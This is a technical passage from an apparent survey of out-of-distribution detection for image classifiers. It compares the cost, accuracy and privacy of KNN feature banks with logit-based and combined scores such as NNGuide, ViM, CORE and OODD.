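Reading the bank from memory can take longer than the arithmetic. If images arrive one at a time, each search has to read all 10.5 GB. That takes about 10 milliseconds on a GPU that reads 1,000 GB per second and about 210 on a CPU that reads 50 GB per second. If the software supports it, a batch of 200 images can share one reading, which reduces the time per image to about 0.05 milliseconds on the GPU and 1 millisecond on the CPU. The bank also takes up nearly half the memory of a 24 GB graphics card and almost all of an 11 GB one, leaving less room for the network and the images.

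### Why the timing studies disagree

On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues measured 7.04 milliseconds per image for MSP and energy, and 10.31 milliseconds, or 46% more, for KNN with the full bank of training features. With 1% of the bank, KNN also took 7.04 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues also used a ResNet-50, but they list KNN among the methods that can increase the computation needed for inference by orders of magnitude.

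Sun and colleagues used an exact index from Faiss, a library for nearest-neighbour search, but don't state their hardware or batch size. Zhang and colleagues timed batches of 200 images on one 24 GB GPU, excluding data loading, but don't name their search library. Without these details, at least two explanations remain possible.

The search may run on a different processor from the network. Suppose a GPU performs 5 trillion multiply-adds per second and a CPU performs 50 billion. The GPU classifies an image in 0.8 milliseconds. Searching the full bank of training features takes another 0.5 milliseconds on the GPU but 52 on the CPU, so classification plus a CPU search would take about 66 times as long as classification alone.

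This can easily happen in a benchmark that uses a GPU. One library detector copies the stored features to main memory and builds an exact Faiss index there. PyTorch-OOD's KNN detector (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.knn*) moves each test feature to the CPU and searches with scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library. It also fixes $k$ at 1 and doesn't scale the features to unit length, so it differs from the published method in accuracy as well as speed.

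Batch size could also account for much of the disagreement. A GPU usually needs far less time per image when it classifies many at once. If batching cut the network's time from 7 milliseconds per image to 0.7, adding the same 3.3-millisecond search would multiply the total time by 5.7 instead of 1.5.

Timings of other detectors also suggest differences in implementation. Zhang and colleagues put ASH in the slow group, although it does little more than find the largest activations and rescale them. In the CORE paper, Yang and colleagues timed its scoring step at under 0.001 milliseconds per image on an A6000 graphics card.

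The Mahalanobis detector took 35.83 milliseconds in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, more than three times as long as KNN with the full bank. Yang and colleagues measured about 0.01 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis scoring step and 0.34 for KNN's. Calculating the Mahalanobis distance to each of 1,000 class means directly takes about 4.2 billion multiply-adds. But the term $z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z$ is the same for every class, so a program that computes it only once needs about 6 million. Sun and colleagues may have timed the slower version.

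The KNN timing of 0.34 milliseconds is for a 105 MB bank, the size of a 1% sample. If search time grew in proportion to the bank, searching the full bank would take 34 milliseconds, about ten times the 3.27 milliseconds that Sun and colleagues measured. A published timing is therefore a poor guide to another system, and anyone deploying KNN will get a better estimate by timing it with their own hardware and batch size.

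Searching takes far more computation when a detector has to score every part of an image. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) used neighbour distances to find unfamiliar objects in driving scenes of 1,280 by 720 pixels. If a transformer divides such a scene into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, it produces 3,600 features. Comparing each with 100,000 stored features of 384 entries takes 138 billion multiply-adds, more than 50 times as many as one search of the full ImageNet bank. A network with finer patches or longer features would need even more. For this reason, the ResNet-50 was the slowest of the four networks timed in the paper.

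### Can a 1% sample replace the full bank?

Storing only a random sample of the training features is the simplest way to reduce both memory and search time. Sun and colleagues kept 1% of the ImageNet features, about 13 per class, and lowered $k$ in proportion, from 1,000 to 10. The table gives the averages over their four OOD sets, in percent.

| ResNet-50 training | FPR95, full bank | FPR95, 1% | AUROC, full bank | AUROC, 1% |
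|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.68 | 54.32 | 84.37 | 84.59 |
| Supervised contrastive | 38.47 | 39.18 | 90.91 | 90.55 |

The largest change in FPR95 on any one OOD set was 1.42 points, for Textures on the contrastive network. A wider test on that network used five random seeds for the sampling, and the best FPR95 stayed similar with 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the features.

Lowering $k$ in proportion keeps the measured distance nearly the same. If a ball around the test feature contains 1,000 features from the full bank, a 1% sample leaves about 10 of them inside, give or take 3. This variation has little effect on the distance when the features have many dimensions. With an intrinsic dimension of 19, one of the estimates mentioned earlier, the ball's radius has to grow by only about 1.4% to hold 30% more features.

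Yang and colleagues found much larger effects. Their table gives KNN's average AUROC over eight OOD sets for three ImageNet networks.

| Network | 1% of the bank | 10% | Full bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 79.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 44.8 | 37.0 | 77.8 |
| Swin-B | 83.6 | 71.4 | 85.9 |

The paper concludes that KNN is catastrophically sensitive to the amount of data and that intermediate amounts can make it worse. But neither the main text nor the appendix reports the value of $k$ or whether it changed with the size of the feature bank, and the choice of $k$ could determine the result.

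Suppose a 1% bank holds 13 features per class. An ID image is 0.6 from the features of its own class and 1.3 from all the others. An OOD image that falls between classes is 1.1 from the features of 100 classes. With $k = 10$, the distance to the $k$th neighbour is 0.6 for the ID image and 1.1 for the OOD image, so the detector ranks them correctly. With $k = 1{,}000$, the ID image's distance rises to 1.3 because its own class has only 13 features. The OOD image has 1,300 features at 1.1, so its distance stays at 1.1 and the detector wrongly ranks it as more in-distribution than the ID image.

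The same reversal would occur with a 10% bank, which has about 128 features per class, but not with the full bank, where most classes have more than 1,000. A fixed $k$ of 1,000 would therefore explain why both small banks failed and the full one worked on the ResNet-50 and ViT. It would also explain why AUROC on the ViT fell well below 50%, since random noise alone would only push the score towards chance. The good result for Swin with a 1% bank fits this explanation less well.

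Other results in the same experiment make it unlikely that the sampled images were unrepresentative. On the ViT, a Mahalanobis detector with unit-length features had an AUROC of 84.1% with 1% of the data and 84.8% with all of it. NNGuide, which multiplies energy by similarity to near neighbours, varied by at most 1.3 points on any of the three networks. Yang and colleagues suggest hubness as the cause, which can't be ruled out, but repeating the experiment with several values of $k$ for each bank would test the simpler explanation first.

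Some evidence also suggests that a small bank can work on a ViT. In the comparison by Park and colleagues described earlier, KNN reached an AUROC of 87.62% on a ViT-B/16, probably with 1% of the features. They used different pretraining and other OOD sets, so the result shows only that a ViT architecture doesn't in itself make sampling fail.

The dispute directly affects the comparison with logit scores. Energy's AUROC averaged 81.8% over the three networks. KNN's averaged 67.1% with the 1% bank, which Yang and colleagues used for their main ImageNet results, and 81.1% with the full bank. Using all the training features therefore cuts energy's lead from 14.7 points to 0.7.

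Some tasks seem to need large banks. Galesso and colleagues tried 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million features on driving scenes, and detection was still improving at 1 million. They used 100,000 for most experiments because larger banks take more computation to search. Their features describe small parts of varied street scenes, so the bank has to cover far more kinds of content than it would for one class of centred objects.

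### Choosing which features to keep

Random sampling can miss rare kinds of training image. Coreset selection instead chooses which features to store so that every feature in the full bank is close to a stored one. The greedy version starts with one feature and repeatedly adds the feature farthest from all those already chosen.

For example, suppose the features lie on a line at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 5 and 10, and the bank has room for three. Starting from 0, greedy selection adds 10, then 5. These three features cover the whole range, but they include both isolated features and only one from the group of four. A random sample of three would on average contain two from that group.

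Greedy selection keeps a representative of a rare but valid training image, so the detector is less likely to flag similar images as OOD. But it is also likely to keep a mislabelled or corrupted image, which can make similar OOD images look in-distribution. Greedy selection also evens out the spacing between features, which removes much of the difference between dense and sparse regions, so the $k$-th distance no longer estimates the density of the original data.

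Galesso and colleagues compared random sampling, greedy selection across the whole bank, and greedy selection within each class. The ranking changed with the network and the size of the bank, but all three performed similarly once the bank was large enough. Greedy selection within each class performed slightly better and was faster to prepare than the whole-bank version. They contrast this with PatchCore, a detector of manufacturing defects, for which greedy selection had greatly outperformed random sampling. Images of one product vary much less than street scenes, so the best selection method may depend on the data.

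Coreset selection runs only once, but the computation it needs grows with the number of features kept. Each step compares the most recently chosen feature with the entire bank, so choosing 12,812 ImageNet features takes about as much arithmetic as searching the full bank once for each of 12,812 images, or 34 trillion multiply-adds. Galesso and colleagues used only random sampling in their test with 1 million features, because preparing the coresets would have taken too much computation.

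*OpenPatch* (2023) represents three-dimensional point clouds by the features of many small patches and uses greedy selection to reduce the number of features stored. It does this separately for each class, then combines the results into one bank, so a large or varied class can't displace the features of a small one.

*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) identifies extreme features in the bank and moves them towards the centre, where most training features lie. This doesn't save any memory, but it addresses the problem of isolated features, which greedy selection can make worse. The likely drawback is that a rare but valid image may lose its close neighbours, because an extreme feature isn't necessarily a mistake.

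### Lower precision and approximate search

Another option is to keep every feature but store it less precisely. Using 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones halves the ImageNet bank to 5.2 GB and should barely reduce accuracy. Rounding changes each entry by at most about 0.05%, so it moves a unit-length feature by at most about 0.0005. Distances between unit-length features range from 0 to 2, and by the triangle inequality, rounding a stored feature changes its distance to a query by no more than it moves the feature.

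Product quantization, a common technique, compresses features further by splitting each vector into pieces and replacing each piece with the closest of a fixed set of typical pieces. Splitting 2,048 entries into 64 pieces, with 256 typical versions of each, lets one byte represent each piece. This shrinks a feature from 8,192 bytes to 64 and the full ImageNet bank to 82 MB, which is less than an uncompressed 1% sample. The error depends on how well the typical pieces fit the data, so the user has to measure it.

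Shorter features would also save space. On the contrastive ResNet-50, the projection head's 128-entry output would need only 0.66 GB, but it detected OOD images less well than the penultimate feature, as described in the previous section.

Approximate search saves time by skipping most of the bank. One common design divides the stored features into groups and records the centre of each. With 1,000 groups, the detector could compare a test feature with the 1,000 centres and then search only the ten closest groups. That takes about 14,000 comparisons instead of 1.28 million.

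If the detector computes the remaining distances exactly, missing a true neighbour can only increase the $k$-th distance, so approximate search can make an image look more OOD but never less. The user should set the threshold with the same approximate index, so that the ID images used for it have the same kind of error. A large $k$ is also harder to use with this design because each group holds about 1,280 features. With $k = 1{,}000$, searching only one or two groups would often miss many of the true neighbours.

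Sun and colleagues argue that KNN is practical because approximate search can handle billions of images in milliseconds. But they used exact search in their own experiments, as Galesso and colleagues did in their timings, so neither group measured how much approximate search reduces detection accuracy.

### Keeping the bank up to date

The bank of training features works only with the network weights that produced it. Suppose retraining changes the feature of a dog photograph from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the final layer changes to match. The classifier gives the same answer, but the new feature is 1.41 away from the old one in the bank. If the user doesn't replace the bank, the detector will flag ordinary dog photographs as out-of-distribution.

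After every change to the layers that produce the features, the user must therefore pass the stored images through the network again, build a new index and set a new threshold. Logit scores need only a new threshold. For ImageNet, computing the features takes about 5,000 trillion multiply-adds, or 17 minutes on the GPU from the earlier example. Training takes much more computation because it processes each image many times and also computes weight updates.

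Access to the images may be a bigger obstacle. Someone who downloads a trained network without its private training data can't build a full bank, but can use MSP or energy immediately. They could build a bank from their own ID images, but it would represent only those images, not the full training set.

Adding new data is simpler when the network stays the same. *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) starts with a bank of 5,000 ID features and adds new ones without retraining the network. When some OOD examples are available in advance, it also stores their features and gives them a larger weight. Each addition needs one pass through the network. However, if an automatic system adds an OOD image to the bank as ID, the detector may then accept similar images.

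### Privacy

Zhang and colleagues warn that detectors such as KNN are vulnerable to privacy attacks because they store features of training images. A stored feature can reveal that a particular image was in the training set, even though the feature itself isn't a readable picture. Someone with the stored features, the network and a copy of a patient's scan can compute the scan's feature and look for a stored one at a distance of almost zero. If the training set contained only patients with a certain disease, a match would also disclose the diagnosis.

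With $k = 1$, someone who sees only the score can still learn about the bank's contents, because a distance of zero strongly suggests that the exact image is in it. A larger $k$, such as 1,000, hides this because one matching feature hardly changes the distance to the $k$th neighbour. Increasing $k$ gives no protection if an attacker obtains the bank itself.

Storing features for only a 1% sample of the training images avoids exposing the other 99%, but the sampled images are no better protected. Storing features at lower precision helps little, because a rounded feature is still far closer to its own image's original feature than to any other image's. Detectors that store only class averages expose less about each image and need much less space, about 8 MB for an ImageNet ResNet-50. Logit-based detectors store no additional training data, although the network's weights can still leak information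 about the training images.

If someone withdraws consent for the use of their image, the operator can immediately delete its feature from the bank. But the image may also have influenced the network's weights, and removing that influence can require retraining the network and then rebuilding the whole bank.

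## Scores that combine distance with logits

Energy and KNN tend to do well on different OOD datasets, so several methods combine a distance with a logit score. A combination should help only if the two scores fail on different inputs, because their sum will usually still miss the OOD images that both miss.

Adding two scores together helps less when they are strongly correlated. Suppose two scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each is on average 1.5 higher for ID images than for OOD images. Each score alone has an AUROC of 86%. Their sum reaches 93% if they are uncorrelated within each group of images, but only 87% if their correlation within each group is 0.75. Adding an unrelated score that has the same standard deviation but is no better than chance lowers the AUROC of a single score from 86% to 77%.

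Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) searched for the best combinations among 28 scores in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*. In one search on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, they selected KNN with energy, which had an AUROC of 90.7%, the same as KNN alone. But a set of four scores beat the best single score by 4.1 points on CIFAR-100's far-OOD sets, and the best combination for ImageNet-200's near-OOD sets gained 4.5 points. Combining more than four scores added almost nothing. These gains are probably optimistic, because the searches used other images from the same OOD datasets, which a user wouldn't normally have.

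The scores also need comparable scales. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, while energy often lies between 5 and 30, so energy would dominate a plain sum. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) converts the scores to p-values before combining them. It argues that rescaling the scores to the same range isn't enough, because their distributions still have different shapes.

### NNGuide

NNGuide, the method that Park and colleagues propose, avoids a sum and multiplies the energy of the test image by its similarity to stored features:

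$$S(x) = E(x)\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)}\cos\!\left(z_{(i)}, z\right).$$

Here $E(x)$ is the test image's energy and $s_{(i)}$ is the energy of a stored training image. The sum covers the $k$ stored features with the largest products of energy and cosine, which aren't necessarily the nearest ones.

Suppose the bank holds three features, A, B and C, with energies of 10, 4 and 9, and $k = 2$.

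| Test image | Energy | Cosines with A, B, C | Products | Mean of top two | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 9 | 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 | 9.0, 3.8, 7.2 | 8.10 | 72.9 |
| Far-OOD | 12 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.30 | 4.0, 2.0, 2.7 | 3.35 | 40.2 |
| Near-OOD | 5 | 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 | 9.0, 3.8, 7.2 | 8.10 | 40.5 |

Energy alone ranks the far-OOD image highest, and the cosines alone can't separate the near-OOD image from the ID one. The product ranks the ID image well above both OOD images. Training image B is the ID image's nearest neighbour, but its low energy keeps it out of the average, which limits the influence of odd training images.

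Multiplying the energy by the similarity term works only if the energy is positive. With an energy of −2, a similarity term of 8 gives −16 and a term of 3 gives −6, so the less familiar image would get the higher score. Park and colleagues note that energy can't be negative if the largest logit is at least zero.

The table gives the average FPR95 (the share of OOD images accepted) on the four ImageNet networks used to compare KNN and energy. It also includes ViM, another combined score.

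| Network | Energy | KNN | NNGuide | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.01 | 42.73 | 27.81 | 29.86 |
| MobileNet | 88.70 | 74.24 | 65.92 | 76.27 |
| ViT-B/16 | 38.44 | 54.45 | 34.20 | 35.16 |
| RegNet-Y/16GF | 24.73 | 31.26 | 16.53 | 21.39 |

NNGuide beat both KNN and the energy score overall on every network, including when ImageNet-V2 was the ID data. On the ResNet-50, it beat them on four of the five OOD sets. The exception was Textures, where KNN accepted 17.45% of the OOD images, NNGuide 24.93% and energy 39.31%. When one score is much better than the other, combining them can work less well than using the better score alone.

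NNGuide's gain over energy was small on a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, with an FPR95 of 64.56% against 66.27%. The ImageNet test left out SSB-hard, the set on which KNN does worst. Yang and colleagues included it in the CORE paper, where NNGuide had a lower AUROC than energy on both transformers (65.6% against 71.5% on a ViT, and 77.3% against 79.1% on a Swin).

To find out where the improvement comes from, Park and colleagues removed parts of the method on the ResNet-50.

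| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 40.01 | 90.80 |
| KNN | 42.73 | 90.19 |
| Sum of energy and KNN | 34.03 | 92.27 |
| Product of energy and KNN | 33.53 | 92.17 |
| NNGuide without the stored energies | 36.23 | 91.81 |
| Similarity term alone | 30.31 | 91.58 |
| NNGuide | 27.81 | 92.89 |

A plain sum or product achieved about half of the reduction in FPR95 and most of the gain in AUROC. The stored energies also seem to matter, because the similarity term alone, which uses no logits from the test image, had a much lower FPR95 than KNN. Park and colleagues attribute this to choosing neighbours with high energies, which leaves out possible outliers. When ViM replaced energy as the base score, NNGuide's improvement became insignificant, as one would expect if ViM already contains much of the distance information.

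### ViM

ViM measures how far a feature lies outside the directions that training features usually occupy, without searching for neighbours. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) motivate this in *ViM* by examining the part of the feature that the final layer ignores. With BiT, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a score based only on the angle between the feature and the space spanned by the class weights had an AUROC of 95.50% on Textures, while no score they computed from logits or probabilities alone exceeded 86.92%.

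ViM itself uses a different subspace, which it finds from the training features.

1. Shift the feature space so that the logits no longer need added constants, and find the main subspace, the directions that account for most of the training features' size. For BiT, with 2,048 feature entries, it has 1,000 dimensions.
2. Remove the part of the test feature inside this subspace. The length of what is left is the residual $R(x)$.
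3. Multiply the residual by a constant $\alpha$ to get a virtual logit for an invented "OOD" class. The constant makes the average virtual logit on training images equal to their average largest logit.
4. Add the virtual logit to the real ones and apply softmax. The probability of the invented class is the OOD score.

Suppose $\alpha = 3$ and two images both have real logits of 6 and 1, so their energy scores are the same. The first image has a residual of 2, so its virtual logit is 6 and the invented class gets a probability of about 50%. The second has a residual of 4, so its virtual logit is 12 and the probability is 99.8%.

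Ranking images by this probability gives the same order as a simple difference. With higher values meaning more ID-like, it is

$$S(x) = E(x) - \alpha R(x).$$

ViM is therefore energy minus a scaled distance from the main subspace, and the two terms can be tested separately. Wang and colleagues measured the following AUROCs, in percent, on BiT.

| OOD set | Energy | Residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
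| OpenImage-O | 84.77 | 80.58 | 91.54 |
| Textures | 81.09 | 97.66 | 98.92 |
| iNaturalist | 84.47 | 76.76 | 89.30 |
| ImageNet-O | 63.59 | 81.57 | 83.87 |
| Average | 78.48 | 84.14 | 90.91 |

The two scores have very different strengths, and ViM beat both on every dataset. However, it ranked only third of nine detectors on iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues link this to the size of the residuals, which averaged 4.65 on iNaturalist and 8.16 on Textures. When an OOD image has a small residual, ViM adds little to the energy score.

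Adding the residual to energy can worsen detection of near-OOD images. *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes ViM as a baseline on the OpenOOD benchmarks. ViM's near-OOD AUROC was 74.98% on CIFAR-100, 78.68% on ImageNet-200 and 72.08% on ImageNet-1K, between 3.8 and 5.9 points below energy. On ImageNet-1K's far-OOD sets, ViM had 92.68%, ahead of both energy and KNN. Combining the scores seems to bring in the weakness of distance scores on near-OOD data as well as their strength on far-OOD data.

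### CORE

CORE divides the feature by the weight vector $w$ of the predicted class. One part points along $w$, and the remainder is perpendicular to it:

$$z_\parallel = \frac{z\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w, \qquad z_\perp = z - z_\parallel.$$

The method first computes the remainders of some training images, averages them within each class and scales each average to unit length. For a test image, it takes the cosine between the image's remainder and the average remainder of its predicted class. It standardises this cosine and the energy using their means and standard deviations on training images, then adds the two.

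For example, suppose the predicted class has weights (1, 0, 0) and an average remainder of (0, 0.6, 0.8). An ID image with the feature (6, 3, 4) has the remainder (0, 3, 4), which points in the same direction as the average, so its cosine is 1. An OOD image with the feature (6, 4, −3) has the same logit of 6 for this class, but its remainder (0, 4, −3) is perpendicular to the average, so its cosine is 0.

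Yang and colleagues argue that the two scores fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular parts of the feature. The geometry doesn't imply this, because energy uses the logits of all classes, and the remainder contributes to every logit except the predicted one. If a second class has weights (0, 1, 0), its logit is 3 for the ID image and 4 for the OOD image, both from the remainder. Perpendicular parts can also vary together, for instance if clear photographs tend to have both a high logit and a typical remainder.

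Among ID images, the measured correlation between the scores ranged from 0.06 on a Swin to 0.49 on a WideResNet, so they are often nearly unrelated, but not always. The next table gives the average AUROC over eight OOD sets for each network.

| Network and ID data | Energy | Remainder alone | CORE | KNN | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 81.5 | 81.5 |
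| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 79.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 73.0 | 85.9 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 44.8 | 80.0 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 83.6 | 88.8 |
| Average | 80.6 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 72.7 | 83.0 |

CORE beat the better of its two component scores by 1.8 to 3.6 points on each of the five networks. Its average of 84.9% was the highest of the 17 detectors compared. The gain was largest on the WideResNet, where the two scores were also most correlated, so correlation alone doesn't predict the gain. The scores were about equally good on that network, which also favours combining them.

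A very high energy can cancel out a very low cosine in the sum, so it doesn't always act as the "or" rule Yang and colleagues describe, which flags an image if either score is abnormal. A smooth version of the minimum is closer to an "or" rule, but it averaged 83.8%, about a point below the sum. Leaving out standardisation lowered the sum's average more, to 82.1%. Stretching the scores to a common range averaged 84.7%, almost as good as standardising them, so the objection in *Combine and Conquer* made little difference here.

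CORE also uses little memory and computation. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, it stores one direction for each of 1,000 classes, or about 8 MB, and scoring takes under 0.001 milliseconds per image. About 13 training images per class are enough, and using the whole training set raised AUROC by at most 0.8 points.

CORE's main weakness is OOD images that closely resemble the training classes, because their remainders can point in the same direction. When the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 was given CIFAR-10 images, CORE had an AUROC of 77.4%, compared with 79.2% for energy and 79.5% for NNGuide. It also scored below energy on SSB-hard for the ResNet-50 (67.6% against 70.3%) and the ViT. But on the Swin, it had the best SSB-hard result of any detector, 83.1%.

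### Do NNGuide's two signals overlap?

The CORE paper criticises NNGuide for multiplying two signals that largely repeat each other. It reports a correlation of 0.75 between them on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, with SVHN as the OOD set. NNGuide did no better than KNN on this network, as expected if the two signals are largely redundant.

The ImageNet results don't fit it. NNGuide beat the better of energy and KNN by 3.9 points on the ResNet-50 and by 4.8 on the Swin. CORE beat the better of its two components by less on those networks, 2.4 and 2.5 points. NNGuide averaged 83.0%, third behind CORE and a Mahalanobis detector with unit-length features.

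The correlation of 0.75 may also overstate the overlap. CORE's signals have a correlation of 0.30 in the same plot, but only 0.08 among ID images and 0.07 on average among OOD images, so the plot's figures probably mix ID and OOD images. Any two useful scores are correlated in such a mixture, because both tend to be higher for ID images. With equal numbers of ID and OOD images and roughly normal scores, two otherwise unrelated scores as accurate as energy and KNN are on SVHN would have a correlation of about 0.34. The reported 0.75 is well above that, so the signals do overlap on this network.

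The main comparison on ImageNet used a bank of 1% of the training features, which hurt KNN badly. Using all the features is a fairer test of whether NNGuide adds anything. With the full bank, NNGuide has an AUROC of 84.6% on the ResNet-50, 79.5% on the ViT and 89.5% on the Swin. It still beats the better of energy and KNN by 2.6 points on the ResNet-50 and 3.6 on the Swin, but by only 0.2 on the ViT.

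Bank size also affects whether CORE has the best average. ComboOOD, which adds a Mahalanobis distance to a nearest-neighbour distance and uses no logits, averaged 80.5% in the main comparison. Replacing its three ImageNet results with those for the full training set raises its average to 85.8%, compared with 85.3% for CORE after the same change.

ComboOOD's small lead depends on the CIFAR-100 networks, where it scored at least 98.5% on LSUN and iSUN. The LSUN images were resized, like the version that OpenOOD v1.5 dropped. Without these two sets, CORE would lead by 85.3% to 84.1%. ComboOOD also needs much more storage, because its full neighbour index takes about 10 GB for ImageNet. With the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, it scored 76.3% on CIFAR-10 images, below even CORE's result.

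### Adding ReAct to KNN

A simpler way to combine the two families is to modify the activations with a shaping method designed for logit-based scores, then measure distances. ReAct, which caps large activations, improves the energy score by lowering inflated logits, but its effect on distances is less obvious.

In the earlier ReAct example, the ID feature (0.9, 1.0, 0.8) and the OOD feature (0.2, 0.3, 5.0) were 55 degrees apart. A cap of 1 corrects the logit, but it also changes the OOD feature to (0.2, 0.3, 1.0), which is closer to the training data, at only 40 degrees from the ID feature. But capping could also remove irrelevant variation among ID images and bring them closer to each other, so only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

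The cap greatly reduced KNN's FPR95 on the contrastive ResNet-50 that Sun and colleagues used, and raised its AUROC by almost 3 points. Park and colleagues, who reported FPR95 for what was probably the same network, found almost no benefit.

| OOD set | KNN | KNN with ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 37.53 | 37.05 |
| SUN | 54.57 | 55.73 |
| Places | 63.34 | 67.99 |
| Textures | 17.45 | 8.92 |
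| Average of these four | 43.22 | 42.42 |
| OpenImage-O | 40.77 | 53.02 |

The cap improved detection on Textures, where KNN was already strong, but worsened it on both scene collections. The average including OpenImage-O rose from 42.73% to 44.54%.

Sun and colleagues used the full bank with $k = 1{,}000$, and Park and colleagues used a 1% sample with $k = 10$. Sampling probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Without ReAct, it had worsened Sun and colleagues' result by less than a point, and their KNN was already 4 points better than Park and colleagues' with the same 1% sample. The two implementations may differ in the level of the cap or in whether they also apply it to the stored features. Until someone repeats both versions on the same weights, users shouldn't count on ReAct to improve KNN.

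ReAct helped NNGuide much more reliably. Over the same four sets, it lowered NNGuide's FPR95 from 26.86% to 19.72%, about the same improvement as for energy alone.

### Storing suspected OOD images during use

While in use, OODD stores the features of the inputs that look most OOD and compares later inputs with them. This adds information that neither the logits nor a bank of training features contains.

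The store is a queue of fixed size, ranging from 128 features for CIFAR-10 to 2,048 for ImageNet. When the queue is full, a new feature enters only if it looks more OOD than the least suspicious one already there, which then leaves. At the start, Yang, Zhu and colleagues fill the store with crops of training images on which the classifier has low confidence. The score is

$$S(x) = \cos\!\left(z, z^{\text{ID}}_{(k)}\right) - \cos\!\left(z, z^{\text{OOD}}_{(5)}\right),$$

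where $z^{\text{ID}}_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th most similar feature in the ID bank and $z^{\text{OOD}}_{(5)}$ is the fifth most similar one in the store. Suppose a dog and an unfamiliar animal both have a cosine of 0.8 with the ID bank. KNN can't separate them. If similar animals have already entered the store, the unfamiliar animal might have a cosine of 0.9 with it and the dog 0.3, which gives scores of −0.1 and 0.5.

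The table shows AUROC on the OpenOOD benchmarks, with and without the store. The KNN version also selects the ID features differently, but on ImageNet-200 the queue alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

| ID data and OOD group | KNN | KNN with store | Energy | Energy with store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 90.64 | 90.96 | 87.58 | 88.41 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 92.96 | 95.77 | 91.21 | 91.59 |
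| CIFAR-100, near | 80.18 | 82.10 | 80.91 | 80.98 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 82.40 | 93.64 | 79.77 | 87.74 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 81.57 | 85.74 | 82.50 | 83.61 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 93.16 | 95.47 | 90.86 | 91.86 |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 71.10 | 72.66 | 75.89 | 76.92 |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 90.18 | 93.84 | 89.47 | 89.97 |

The 11-point gain for KNN on CIFAR-100's far-OOD sets is the largest from any combination in this section. On ImageNet-1K's near-OOD sets, however, KNN with the store was still more than three points behind plain energy. The method uses KNN scores to select suspected OOD images for the store, so if near-OOD images score as in-distribution, few of them are added.

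These results also come from favourable tests, in which many OOD images of the same kind arrive. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, at least 1,948 of the 2,048 places in the ImageNet queue must hold unusual ID images or the initial crops. ID images of a rare breed could then fill part of the queue and cause the detector to flag later images of that breed. Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested such a mixture and found that AUROC settled after a few batches, but they compared different ways of filling the queue, not OODD with plain KNN. They also found that a very large queue collects more ID images and reduces accuracy.

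Stored images suspected of being OOD can become less useful when the OOD data change. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Yang, Zhu and colleagues presented Textures, Places365 and SVHN in different orders. AUROC on Places365 was 85.16% when it came first and 80.19% when it came last, compared with 79.43% without stored images. An image's score therefore depends on which images came before it, and a threshold set before deployment to accept 95% of ID images may later accept a different share.
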